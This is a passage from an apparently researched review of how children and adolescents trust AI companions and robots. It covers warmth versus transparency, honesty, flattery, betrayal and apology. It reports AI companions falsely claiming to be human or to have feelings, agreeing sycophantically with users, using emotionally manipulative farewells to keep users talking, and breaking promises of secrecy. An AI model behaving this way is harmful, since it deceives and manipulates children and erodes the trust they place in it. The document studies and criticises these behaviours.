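The effect on trust was the smallest of the five and probably the least reliable. The researchers reported that the effects on human-likeness, likability and closeness remained when they added further controls, such as how often the adolescents used ChatGPT, but they did not list trust among them. They also measured trust with a single scale from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". A thirteen-year-old could have taken that to mean believing the advice, telling the chatbot a secret or feeling sure that it would not be unkind. Because neither chatbot made a mistake, the ratings cannot show whether warmth makes adolescents keep believing a source after an error.

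The transparent chatbot both disclosed that it had no feelings and spoke more stiffly than the relational one, so the experiment can't show which difference lowered its ratings. The fictional pupil also behaved differently, thanking only the relational chatbot. Nobody tested a chatbot that was both warm and frank, such as one that said something like "I'm a computer program, so I never have to do group projects, but that sounds like a miserable afternoon."

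### Who preferred the warmer chatbot

Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and 19% thought them equally good. Another 27 wanted to chat with neither, compared with 35 who chose the transparent one. Parents choosing for their child were twice as likely to prefer the transparent style (29%), often because they wanted the child to be reminded that AI has no genuine feelings. But 53% of parents chose the relational style, so a company could meet most parents' preference with a companion that claims to care about children.

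Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. They also had poorer peer relationships than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. The groups did not reliably differ in depressive symptoms, and the difference in social isolation was too weak to show which groups differed.

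In Kim and colleagues' study, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had ordinary levels of anxiety, scoring 51.3 on a scale where 50 is the average for young people. Those who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, scoring 44.9. The researchers describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, which is true as a comparison but could suggest that these adolescents were unusually anxious. Liking a chatbot that claims to care seems to be typical at this age and is not in itself a sign of trouble. The study took all its measurements at once, so it cannot show whether anxious adolescents seek out warm chatbots or whether using them makes adolescents more anxious.

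### A robot with a mind, a heart or a body

Younger children also change their opinion of a machine based on what someone says it can think or feel. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, ran three studies with 287 US children aged six to nine. An experimenter showed them pictures of the same NAO robot in different colours and described each as having different capacities. The Mind robot could remember things and make choices. The Heart robot could feel happy or sad, feel love and tell nice from mean. The Body robot could get hungry, tired or sick, and a fourth robot could do none of these things. In the second study, the experimenter also said which capacities each robot lacked, and 96 children rated the robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

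| Average rating (0 to 3) | Mind | Heart | Body | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| How much would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| How much would you want to be friends? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |

It makes more sense to learn from a robot because it can remember things and work them out, provided that description is true, than because it gets hungry. Yet children were more willing to learn from the Body robot, which they knew could not understand anything, than from the fourth robot, which had no capacities at all. This may be partly because the fourth robot was described as unable to do "any of the things that you can do", which a child might reasonably take to include talking.

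In the third study, half of another 96 children heard two robots give different names to an unfamiliar object. From about age seven and a half, children sided with the Mind robot over the Heart robot, while younger children chose at random. The other half said which robot's sharing they would copy, and showed no clear preference between Mind and Heart at any age. So older children do not believe a machine's factual claims just because they think it is loving, at least when a smarter machine disagrees.

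The opposite approach is to tell children what a machine lacks. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by van Straten, Peter and Kühne in which a social robot acknowledged being a machine without human psychological capacities. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, this openness makes even young children see a robot as less human, feel less close to it and trust it less. The adolescents' ratings of the transparent chatbot in 2025 show the same pattern. Some of this loss of trust is probably good calibration, because a child who learns that a robot has no feelings has less reason to count on its goodwill. But she has no new reason to doubt what it says about spiders, and if she starts to doubt that too, she trusts it too little. Researchers would need to measure trust in a robot's goodwill and trust in its information separately to tell which had fallen.

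Children of five or six attribute many mental abilities to a chatbot even when nobody tells them it has any. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children made up stories with a parent and with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4, in either order, and then with both together. Afterwards they answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do. On scales from 0 to 5, Fluffo averaged 4.4 for knowing and learning, 4.0 for perceiving and 3.6 for having emotions, while parents averaged between 4.6 and 5.0 on every scale. Some of these beliefs were partly right, since speech-recognition software did pass what the children said to the chatbot.

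The researchers also recorded blood flow at the front of the brain with light sensors in a cap, and could analyse data from 18 of the children. When alone with Fluffo, children who credited it with more perception showed more activity in a region that people use to think about other minds. When a parent joined in, the same children showed less activity there. The researchers suggest that the parent may have helped them make sense of Fluffo. But the session with both the parent and Fluffo always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new, and the study did not measure trust. These results give parents only a weak reason to sit with a young child who is using a chatbot.

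### Three demands of honesty

People who want a companion to be honest may want any of three things: that what it says about the world is true, that it tells the truth about itself (including that it is software), or that it does not express feelings it does not have, whether in words, tone of voice or an animated face. Even saying "I'm sorry" may violate the third.

A companion can meet some of these demands and fail others. The relational chatbot in the adolescents' transcript said it was proud, though it never claimed to be human. The transparent chatbot said it had no feelings, but it supported its advice with "Research shows" and named no research. Standards bodies have begun to address displays of feeling separately. In June 2026, the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice on emulated empathy in general-purpose AI, as its working group's chair describes in Tech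 Policy Press' *Intimate functionality, a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation*.

Pretend play seems to require a companion to say false things about itself. The researchers introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, and the children could ask about its favourite food. Constant reminders that the companion is a language model would spoil this kind of game. Pretending is not lying when both players know it is a game, so a companion can play a character honestly if the child can get a straight answer when she wants one.

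Some AI companions say they are human when asked. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, records how several chatbots answered "Are you human?" in November 2026. On Character.ai, a time-travelling character said yes, and a character based on Oscar Wilde insisted that he was "quite human". An adult who knows that Wilde died in 1900 will take this as part of the performance, but a ten-year-old who has never heard of him may not. A chatbot on the app Nastia was more truthful about being a machine, but not about feelings: "I'm not quite human, but I feel very much alive in here."

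When a child asks during a pretend game whether the companion is a person, the companion often cannot tell whether the question is part of the game. It should say that it is a computer program and then offer to go on playing. Dropping the character unnecessarily interrupts the game for a few seconds, which is much less serious than the risk that a child who really wants to know will go away believing she has been talking to a person.

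The question "Do you love me?" is harder, because a child who asks it may want comfort more than information. "Yes, so much!" misrepresents what the companion is and fakes a feeling. "No, I'm software" meets all three demands, but a five-year-old may hear it as a rejection. Adding that her family loves her is risky. It will usually be true, but the companion may have no way to know, and this child may be asking because she doubts it. No one can prove that a machine feels nothing, since philosophers still disagree about what consciousness requires. A defensible answer might be, "I'm a computer program, so I don't love people the way a person can. Did something happen today that made you ask?" The follow-up question shows attention without claiming affection, and it gives the child a chance to say what is wrong.

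When a child shows a companion her story and asks whether it is good, "It's the best story I've ever read!" fails both as a judgment of the story and as a show of delight. The companion can avoid this without being harsh by saying, "The dragon turning out to be the teacher is a real surprise, but I lost track of who had the key," which is truthful, encouraging and more useful to her.

### Agreement and pressure to stay

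Flattery does more damage when it takes the form of agreement, because it distorts the record a child uses to judge accuracy. Suppose a girl tests a companion on ten questions whose answers she thinks she knows, and she is wrong about two of them. A companion that answers all ten correctly will seem to her to have made two mistakes, unless it persuades her otherwise, while one that agrees with whatever she says will seem perfect. The rule of succession, a sensible method for estimating accuracy from past answers, would then lead her to expect the truthful companion's next answer to be right 75% of the time and the flatterer's 92%.

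Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions, on 24 November 2026. The paper identifies excessive agreement as a risk, according to *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026), an article by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age. The article also describes research by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, in which 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is relative, so if people had sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have done so in about 60.

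In three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked with an overly agreeable AI became surer that they were right and less willing to patch up a disagreement. They also tended to trust and prefer the AI that agreed with them. In a separate three-week experiment, participants who used an agreeable AI became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. By the end, they were almost as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. Children of the Digital Age notes that the *Science* experiments do not show how children would respond to years of such agreement. Children may be more vulnerable than adults because they have had less practice at being wrong, or less vulnerable because parents and teachers correct them every day.

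Companions can also pressure users who try to leave. Ofcom's paper highlights a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, whose results appear in Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026). The researchers said goodbye to companion apps and examined the replies. Across five general companion apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, the wellness chatbot Flourish, produced none, so this behavior is evidently avoidable. The apps may have changed since the study.

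In experiments with 3,458 US adults, some manipulative farewells led people to send up to 16 times as many further messages as an ordinary goodbye did, though the typical effect was smaller. People may have stayed out of guilt, curiosity or annoyance, so sending more messages doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the companion more. De Freitas has since proposed that some users become attached to a companion because they believe it needs them. If that happens in children, it is worrying that Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's participants were willing to befriend a robot that could feel tired and sick.

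The three demands of honesty would rule out only some of this pressure. They would forbid "I'll be lonely until you come back" because it fakes a feeling, but "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you about your story" may be true and still keep a child from her dinner. A companion for children therefore needs a separate rule about ending conversations, which could be as simple as saying goodbye when the child does.

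Relatively few children may seek a chatbot's company. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports Ofcom's finding that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to. But a chatbot can also flatter a child who only wants help with homework.

### Whether warmth causes overtrust

Making a chatbot warmer could lead adolescents to trust it more while making it less reliable. Adolescents rate a chatbot as more trustworthy when it uses warm language, even though warmth is no evidence that its answers are right. In research by Ibrahim and colleagues in *Nature* in April 2026, which Children of the Digital Age also describes, five AI models trained to respond more warmly became about 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task. Because people prefer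 AI that agrees with them, a company that follows its users' ratings will tend to make the problem worse.

Warmth's effect on accuracy may matter more than its effect on trust. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 10% of a child's questions wrong, and she believes 70% of its answers, whether they are true or false. A warmer version gets 20% wrong, and she believes 80%. Out of 100 answers from each, she will believe 7 false ones from the plain chatbot and 16 from the warm one. Even if she believed only 70% of the warm chatbot's answers, she would still believe 14 false ones. Developers who want a warm companion should therefore first check that it is as accurate as the plain one.

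The claim that warmth makes children believe more falsehoods is the weakest part of the argument. The adolescents' trust ratings differed by less than a third of a point and may not have measured belief. The few children who met a friendly but mistaken chatbot in Liu and colleagues' biology game all questioned it.

Defenders of warmth reply that a child may give up on a lesson with a cold companion, or keep quiet about something that frightens her. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which adults felt less lonely after talking with relational chatbots because they felt heard, and interviews in which parents saw chatbots as a place to rehearse awkward conversations. Of the 19 children who named a favourite storytelling session, 15 chose one that included Fluffo. However, there was no plainer chatbot for comparison, so the animation or the novelty may have appealed to them more than the friendly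 manner. None of this evidence shows that warmth helps children learn or leads a distressed child to speak up sooner.

People may not need to trust a companion much to confide in it. In Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a UK survey of people aged 18 to 24, two in five had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit". If adolescents are similar, they might still confide in a companion that lost a little of their trust by being frank about what it is. It could also be patient, ask what happened next and say that being ignored by a whole group sounds miserable, without claiming to be hurt or proud. To find out whether that is warm enough, researchers would have to vary how friendly a chatbot sounds separately from whether it claims to have feelings, have adolescents discuss real problems with it, and include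 some wrong answers to see who believes them.

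## Mistakes, lies and broken promises: what counts as betrayal

A companion can let a child down even when its facts are right, for example by passing on a secret or dropping a plan it said it would carry out with the child. Such failures threaten relational trust more than epistemic trust, and children may judge them differently from wrong answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from children aged three to eleven dealing with people or puppets, and the most informative study of how a lie affects later trust tested adults.

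### Kinds of failure

A *competence failure* comes from a lack of knowledge or ability. An *integrity failure* is a failure of honesty or good faith, such as a lie or a broken promise. A *betrayal* is an integrity failure towards someone who was relying on the other's goodwill or on a commitment the other had made. A stranger who sends a tourist the wrong way for fun has lied to her but hardly betrayed her, whereas her brother would betray her by doing the same thing.

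A wrong answer doesn't reveal which kind of failure produced it. Suppose again that a talking toy says a spider has six legs.

| What lay behind the answer | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The microphone picked up "beetle" instead of "spider" | Competence |
| The toy's language model had learned something false | Competence |
| The maker had the toy give some wrong answers so that families would pay for a better version | Integrity |
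| The maker did this after promising the family that the toy would never mislead their child | Integrity, and betrayal |

The child hears the same words each time, but ideally she would draw different conclusions depending on the cause. If the microphone was at fault, she should speak louder. If the model was wrong about spiders, she should be warier of what it says about other small animals. But if the maker was willing to deceive her for money, she has reason to doubt everything the toy says, including that it keeps her secrets. An integrity failure justifies broader distrust than a competence failure because it is evidence about motives, which can affect what the toy says on any subject, rather than about one subject or skill.

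Some failures, such as forgetting, are hard to classify. A father who forgets his daughter's school play has not lied, and he may just have a poor memory. But people tend to remember what matters to them, so she may reasonably be hurt. If an AI companion forgets her birthday because its maker limits how much text it stores, the lapse isn't evidence of how much it cares.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

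Early research following the psychologist Jean Piaget suggested that children under about eight pay little attention to a speaker's beliefs when judging a false statement. In *Breaking the Mold*, Siegal and Peterson (1996) re-examined the claim that young children call every false statement a lie. They showed two teddy bears to children aged three to five. Only one bear had seen that some good-looking bread was mouldy. If both bears say the bread is good to eat, only the bear that saw the mould can be lying.

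Later experiments also suggest that Piaget's tradition set the age too high. In Nurmsoo and Robinson's tunnel game, children, most of them aged three to six, were more willing to believe a puppet whose earlier errors came from a lack of information than one whose errors did not. Both kinds of error were mistakes, however. To recognise a lie, a child also has to see that the speaker knew the truth and wanted her to believe something else.

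Three-year-olds have great difficulty mistrusting a malevolent speaker. According to *Epistemology for Beginners*, they can fail to do so even when the speaker has misled them in as many as ten rounds in a row, although they prefer nice speakers to mean ones when they have a choice. Children get much better at rejecting false claims at around four or five. Liu, Vanderbilt and Heyman found in 2013 that children trusted a speaker less after seeing the speaker try to trick others, even when the trick turned out well, but that five- and six-year-olds gave more weight to whether the speaker had been right.

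Children can therefore stop believing a speaker without deciding that the speaker is dishonest. Ronfard and Lane followed up their sticker game in *Children’s and adults’ epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (2019), in which Tracy looked into both cups and then named the wrong one six times in a row. They tested 66 children aged four to seven at a Boston museum and 62 adults online. Both groups mostly followed her first claim. After one error, the children followed her less often than chance, as in the earlier game. Adults fell below chance only after she had been wrong three times.

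When asked at the end whether Tracy had named the wrong cup on purpose or by mistake, about half the children said by mistake, while nearly all the adults said on purpose. Children aged about five and a half or over were more likely than younger ones to think it was deliberate.

The adults' explanation was better, because a person guessing between two cups would be wrong six times in a row only once in 64 attempts, and Tracy had looked. Someone who is always wrong in this game must know where the sticker is. That probably explains why adults thought she was smarter after her first error than before it, though they came to think she was less nice. Children's opinion of her fell from "very nice" to "a little nice" after the first error and then hardly changed.

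Whether Tracy was confused or lying made no difference to finding stickers, because the sticker was in the other cup either way, but it would matter a great deal to a child deciding whether to tell her a secret. Ronfard and Lane suggest that children, having formed a milder view of Tracy, might also trust her again sooner than adults if she began to tell the truth, but their experiment ended without testing this.

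### Promises kept and broken

A broken promise differs from a false statement because a promise is more than a claim about the future. Isella, Kanngiesser and Tomasello (2019), in *Children’s selective trust in promises*, define it as committing oneself to a future action that the hearer wants. Somebody who says "I promise to bring the cake" is committed to making that true, while somebody who says "Tom is a dancer" is committed to it already being true.

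Children learn the rules of promising gradually. Isella and colleagues cite research in which three-year-olds protested when someone broke a promise to them. By six, children blamed people who deliberately broke a commitment but not those who were prevented from keeping one. They began to excuse unfulfilled intentions ("I am going to go swimming") and predictions ("You will feel better tomorrow") only at about nine, while still blaming people for broken promises. A seven-year-old may therefore take it as a promise when a companion says it will remember her hamster's name.

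Isella and colleagues tested whether 264 German children aged three to seven use this understanding when deciding whom to trust. Each child was doing a puzzle whose last pieces were out of reach. After the child watched films of two animal puppets, both puppets promised to fetch the pieces, and the child chose which one should do it. In the first films, one puppet kept a promise to brush its teeth or tidy up its toys, and the other broke the same promise. In later films, the promises were to help a bear by watering its plants or clearing away its toys. To separate the effect of the promise from that of the help, the last experiment showed either both puppets or neither helping the bear, when only one had promised to.

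The table shows how often children chose the puppet that had kept its promise or, in the last two rows, the one that had made a promise. Each figure comes from 24 children who chose twice, and guessing would give 50%.

| What the two puppets had done | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept v broke a promise to brush teeth or tidy up | 50% | 60% | 52% | 69% | – |
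| Kept v broke a promise to help | – | 50% | 73% | – | – |
| Both helped, one had promised | – | – | 67% | – | 63% |
| Neither helped, one had promised | – | – | 44% | – | 48% |

Only three of these results are clearly better than chance: the six-year-olds with the first films, and the five-year-olds when the promise was to help or when both puppets had helped. Trust based on promises therefore seems to begin at five or six, about two years later than trust based on accurate naming. Isella and colleagues point out that children saw one kept or broken promise per puppet, while naming experiments usually show three or four answers, so the gap may be partly due to the children having less evidence.

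The last row matters most for betrayal. Neither puppet had helped the bear, but one had also broken its word. If children thought breaking a promise was worse than just being unhelpful, they should have avoided that puppet, but they did not clearly do so. One child did see the difference, explaining that the giraffe didn't have to tidy up because it had never said it would, whereas the cow had said it would and then hadn't. With so few children in the study, they may still have moderately penalized the broken promise. Based on the published averages, five-year-olds could plausibly choose the promise-breaker anywhere from about 28% to 60% of the time. The puppet had also broken its promise to a bear, not to the child.

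### Partners who keep everything

In *Trusting Wisely* (Wang and Warneken, 2026), 96 US children aged 6 to 11 played a repeated trust game in which they could lose their own coins. They played 40 rounds on a computer, 20 with each of two partners. In each round, the child could keep one coin or send it to the partner with three more, and the partner then either split the four coins evenly or kept them all. One partner split the coins 80% of the time and the other 20%. The partners were computer programs, but the experimenters said they were children at home and pretended to phone to check that they were ready. Afterwards, 71 of the 96 children said they had believed this.

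A child who kept a coin was sure of having one coin, while sharing it returned an average of 1.6 coins from the fair partner and 0.4 from the unfair one. Over the whole game, a child who always shared with the fair partner and never with the unfair one would get 52 coins on average. A child who never shared would get 40, and a child who shared half the time with each partner would also average 40.

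Children shared more with the fair partner, but only by about eight percentage points, or roughly one coin over the game. The difference did not grow reliably over the rounds. Older children shared more overall but were not clearly more selective. At the end, 60 of the 96 children could say which partner had shared more, compared with about 48 expected from guessing. Even among those 60, the difference in sharing was only about 13 points.

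Wang and Warneken also fitted a learning model, in which the child's expectation that a partner will share changes after each round by a fraction of her surprise:

new expectation = old expectation + λ × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the partner shares and 0 if the partner takes everything. The learning rate, λ, is the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome by which a child adjusts the expectation. For children aged 10 and 11, λ started at 0.31, so one refusal would lower a child's estimate of the chance that a partner would share from 50% to about 35%. For six- and seven-year-olds it started at 0.07, and the same refusal would lower the estimate only to about 47%. The rate fell in later rounds. In the oldest group it was already about 0.01 by the second round with a partner, which would mean that these children's expectations depended almost entirely on the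 first round. However, the estimated speed of this fall was at the top of the range the researchers allowed, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

Six-year-olds had done better in a simpler version by Rosati and colleagues in 2019, where they knew each partner's past behaviour from the start. Over eight rounds, their trust in the good partner rose and their trust in the bad one fell. Four-year-olds came to trust both partners less, as though one partner's greed had lowered their opinion of the other. A young child whose talking toy breaks a promise might similarly become warier of a reliable toy.

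The unfair partner may not have betrayed anyone. Wang and Warneken distinguish the risk of betrayal by a person from the risk of losing a bet or a dice roll, but their experiment had no game of chance for comparison. The partners also said nothing and made no promises. A child who lost her coins could have felt cheated or simply seen the blue player as a bad bet.

### Whether a lie does lasting damage

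Finding out what a lie adds to a bad act requires keeping the act the same and varying only what the person said beforehand. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) did this in *Promises and lies*, using a seven-round trust game with 262 adults, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each round, a participant could take $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner chose how much to return. The experimenters had scripted the partner to return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants saw the partner's decision each time, even if they had not passed the money.

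Half of the participants also received a handwritten note before each of the first two rounds. The first said the partner would return $12, and the second said, "I'll really return $12 this time." Both were false. Schweitzer and colleagues call this deception, though the notes were also broken promises as Isella and colleagues define the term.

Among participants who received no message after round 2, deception limited the recovery of trust but did not deepen its initial collapse. In round 3, people who had only seen bad behaviour and people who had also read false promises were equally unlikely to pass the money. The groups separated as the partner went on behaving well, and by round 6 the deceived participants were passing about 36 percentage points less often. Schweitzer and colleagues also estimated where trust would eventually settle. The estimated earnings imply that about 89% of participants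 would pass without the deception and 52% with it.

Before round 3, some participants received a new promise that $9 would be returned every time. The promise raised the chance that they would pass the money in that round by about 58 percentage points if they had not been deceived earlier, but by only about 7 if they had. Among participants who had not been deceived, good behaviour alone had restored trust by the later rounds almost as well as good behaviour with a promise.

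This evidence is too weak to show that deceived people never fully recover their trust, because participants saw only a few fair rounds and the long-term figures come from a model. The false notes also persuaded more people to pass money in round 2 and lose it. Deceived participants had therefore suffered more losses as well as more lies, and the losses might explain some of the lasting distrust. In Schweitzer and colleagues' data, people who trusted early and lost tended to recover faster, which is evidence against that explanation, but those people may just have been more trusting by nature.

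No study of children seems to have tested Schweitzer and colleagues' contrast. Isella and colleagues proposed studying a different question, whether a promise can win back children's trust after someone has deceived them or failed to cooperate. They also compared two puppets that both failed to help, one of which had promised to. This comes close to the contrast in one respect, because it added a broken promise to the same failure. But it measured a single choice between the puppets and gave neither a chance to regain trust.

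In *Updating trust* (Bhatti, Lane and Ronfard, 2024), 201 children aged four to eight played 11 rounds of the sticker game with a speaker who was wrong in the first five rounds and right in the last six. Before the game, the researchers told some children that the speaker was honest and others that the speaker was dishonest. They told a third group nothing about the speaker's honesty, according to the materials posted as *Updating Trust (Study 1)* (Bhatti, Lane and Ronfard, 2022). Another 144 children heard one of the two descriptions and then saw a less predictable mix of right and wrong answers.

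The description strongly influenced children in the earliest rounds, when they had little else to go on. Later, when the speaker's record left the next answer hard to predict, only children of about seven and over still used it. Older children can apparently use what they know of someone's character to interpret an ambiguous record. If an honest speaker starts being right after five errors, she has probably corrected whatever caused them, but a dishonest one may be trying to mislead the listener later. However, the children had only heard that the speaker was dishonest. This warned them not to rely on her, so her false answers did not betray their trust.

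A direct test would need only a small change to Wang and Warneken's game. Both groups would meet a partner who takes all the coins in the first few rounds and then shares fairly, but one group would first hear the partner promise to share. Children would have to see the partner's choice even in rounds when they kept their own coin, as the adults in Schweitzer and colleagues' study did. Otherwise a child who stopped sharing would never find out that the partner had improved, and researchers couldn't tell whether the child still distrusted the partner or just hadn't seen the change. Similarly, a child at home who stops talking to a companion won't notice that a new version keeps its promises.

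### Whether an AI companion can betray a child

One argument holds that an AI companion cannot betray a child. Betrayal requires goodwill or a commitment for the betrayer to violate. Goodwill means caring what happens to someone, and a commitment, at least in the account of promising that Isella and colleagues use, expresses an intention to do something. On this argument, an AI companion cares about nothing and intends nothing, however fluently it talks, so its failure is something like bad luck, which may disappoint or even harm the child but does not betray her.

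A companion could arguably intend to keep a promise if it stores its promises, checks them before acting and turns down requests that would break them. It would then be doing much of what people do when they keep their word, and it is not obvious that it must also feel resolve. But a chatbot that says "I promise" because the phrase suits the conversation, and keeps no record of having said it, has made no commitment even by this generous standard.

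Another reply is that the child may reasonably believe the companion cares about her and has made a commitment to her. The five- and six-year-olds who made up stories with the animated red panda Fluffo credited it with many emotions. The warmer chatbot in Kim, Xie and Yang's transcripts told a pupil that it cared and would always be there to listen. It is reasonable for a six-year-old to take such words at face value, particularly if her parents gave her the toy.

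This reply explains why she would feel betrayed, but it doesn't show that she was. A man who mislays his wallet and thinks his friend stole it also feels betrayed, though he wasn't. One important difference is that nobody caused his mistake, whereas somebody designed the companion to sound as though it cared.

The most convincing reply is that the company can betray a child even if its product can't. Its employees can make promises, know whether they are sincere, and profit when a child believes them. A six-year-old who has never heard of the company can still be betrayed by it, just as a trustee who spends an orphan's inheritance betrays her even if she is too young to know he exists.

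The company might answer that the model generated the promise and no employee wrote it. That does affect what kind of failure it is. If the company knew that its companion regularly promised secrecy it could not provide, and sold it anyway, that is an integrity failure. If the company tested carefully and missed a rare case, that is closer to a competence failure. Not testing at all is somewhere in between, because the company never checked whether its companion's promises could be kept.

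It is also more practical to say that the company betrayed the child, because blaming the toy directs her anger, and her parents', at an object that cannot be held responsible.

Children may not see a machine's failures as betrayals. The three- to six-year-olds in Stower and colleagues' study tended to think that a person's errors were deliberate and a robot's were not. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) found that trust in an AI partner appeared more resilient than trust in a human one in repeated trust games. People might forgive a machine more easily because they don't suspect it of malice. If children do the same, they will be hurt less, but they may also keep trusting a product whose maker has deceived them.

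### Three cases

**A toy promises secrecy and sends the transcript to a parent.** A toy bear tells a seven-year-old, "I won't tell anyone," so she tells it that she broke a vase. That evening her mother reads the conversation in the bear's app. If the company built the app, it knew the promise was false, so this is an integrity failure. It is also a betrayal by the company, because the girl relied on the promise when she confided in the bear. Her mother may share the blame if she knew about the promise and let her daughter believe it, although a parent can have good reasons to read a young child's conversations.

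It is a betrayal even if the girl never finds out. If her mother never mentions the vase, the girl's trust will not change, and she will confide again in a toy that has already passed on one secret. Keeping the promise would not always be better, since a child might tell the bear that someone is hurting her. The company's mistake was to let the bear make the promise. The bear could have said, "Your mum can read what we talk about," before the girl told it about the vase.

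**A robot errs on purpose as a game.** A robot tells a four-year-old that cows say "woof" and waits for him to shout that they don't. This isn't a lie, because the robot's makers want him to catch the error. But the game misleads him if he doesn't know he is playing, and half the children in Ronfard and Lane's study thought six errors in a row were accidental. The robot should therefore announce the game, choose facts he already knows and give the right answer after each round. The game also differs from a case where a machine is wrong because it is openly unwilling to help, as in one condition of Flanagan and colleagues' *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*.

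He also needs to leave out the game answers when he judges the robot's accuracy. Suppose it has answered nine of his ten serious questions correctly. By the rule of succession, he should expect its next serious answer to be right 83% of the time. If he also counts ten deliberate errors from the game, the estimate drops to 45%, and he will trust a fairly good source too little. The opposite problem arises if the robot makes a real mistake and then says it was joking. This would turn a competence failure into an integrity failure, because the excuse is a lie even though the original answer was not.

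**A companion's personality changes after an update.** A fourteen-year-old has talked every night for months to a companion with a dry sense of humour. One morning it is always cheerful and no longer gets her jokes. It has said nothing false, and the change may have made it safer. People also change, after an illness or a new job, and their friends may grieve for who they used to be without having been betrayed.

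Whether the company betrayed her depends on what it led her to rely on. If it advertised a friend who would never change, or let the companion say so, it broke a commitment. If it told users from the start that updates would change the companion, and warned them before this one, it did not betray her, though she still suffered a loss. The same test applies to a company that withdraws a companion altogether.

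The update also makes the fourteen-year-old's past experience with the companion less useful for judging whether to trust it. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* describes a trust game in which one partner returned a lot at first and then an average amount, while another returned little at first and then improved to average. Adolescents and adults trusted the improving partner more as it improved, but kept trusting the declining one about as much as before. If teenagers are equally lenient with software, she may be slow to notice that a changed companion has also become less accurate or less discreet. She would notice the missing jokes at once, but they would give her little information about who can read her messages.

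## Apology, correction and forgiveness after an error

Suppose a talking toy tells a six-year-old that spiders have six legs, and her teacher marks that answer wrong on a worksheet. When she complains, the toy says it is very sorry. She may then forgive it, feel less upset, want to play with it again, or believe what it says next about whales. Experiments show that an apology can have one of these effects without the others.

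*Developing conceptions of forgiveness across the lifespan* describes how the psychologist Worthington and colleagues distinguish *decisional* forgiveness, a change in how someone intends to behave towards a wrongdoer, from *emotional* forgiveness, in which kinder feelings replace resentment. A child might decide to be civil to an AI companion after it makes a mistake while still feeling cross with it.

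Most research on children is about people who damaged something, usually by accident. The most detailed experiment with a machine used a scripted robot for about ten minutes. Studies of chatbots that apologise or correct themselves have tested only adults.

### What an apology changes

In *Making Amends*, Drell and Jaswal (2016) had 64 children aged six and seven build towers from plastic cups beside an adult research assistant. When a child's tower was nearly finished, the assistant asked to borrow a cup and knocked the tower over (University of Virginia, *‘Sorry’ Doesn’t Heal Children’s Hurt, But It Mends Relations*). She then apologised without prompting, apologised when prompted, helped to rebuild part of the tower, or did nothing to make amends.

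Children who heard an apology felt just as bad as those who did not, but they later gave the assistant more stickers. Only the children whose tower she helped rebuild felt better, and they were also generous with their stickers.

Another 16 children only imagined the accident. They expected an unprompted apology to make them feel better and a prompted one to do very little, but they were wrong about both. Among the children who really lost their towers, an unprompted apology did not improve their mood, and even a prompted one made them share more. Asking children how they would react to a companion's apology may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do. However, with only about 16 children for each kind of response, Drell and Jaswal could easily have missed a modest improvement in mood.

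In *He Didn't Want Me to Feel Sad*, by Smith and Harris (2012), children who received an apology felt better than those who did not. The children, aged four to seven, had learned that another child, who was supposed to share some attractive stickers, had kept them all. Those who received an apology also thought the other child was nicer and more remorseful, and this impression of remorse statistically accounted for the improvement in mood.

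The two results may differ because keeping the stickers was a choice and knocking over the tower looked like an accident. Learning that someone regrets a selfish choice changes how a child interprets it, but an adult's apology for knocking over the tower doesn't rebuild it. A companion's wrong answer is more like the accident. The girl probably doesn't think the toy meant to make her lose a mark, and its apology doesn't correct her worksheet.

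Children respond to an explicit apology at a younger age than they respond to remorse alone. In the experiments reported in *The Emergence of Forgiveness in Young Children* (Oostenbroek and Vaish, 2018), an adult tore a child's drawing, apparently by accident. Five-year-olds were more forgiving if the adult showed remorse, even without an explicit apology. Four-year-olds were more forgiving of one adult than another only if that adult had apologised and the other had not. Each group had only 20 children. The John Templeton Foundation's *The development of forgiveness* lists the signs of forgiveness the researchers looked for, including judging the adult more favourably, wanting to go on playing with the adult and giving the adult small gifts. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2011) had found the same age difference in *Young Children's Responses to Guilt Displays*.

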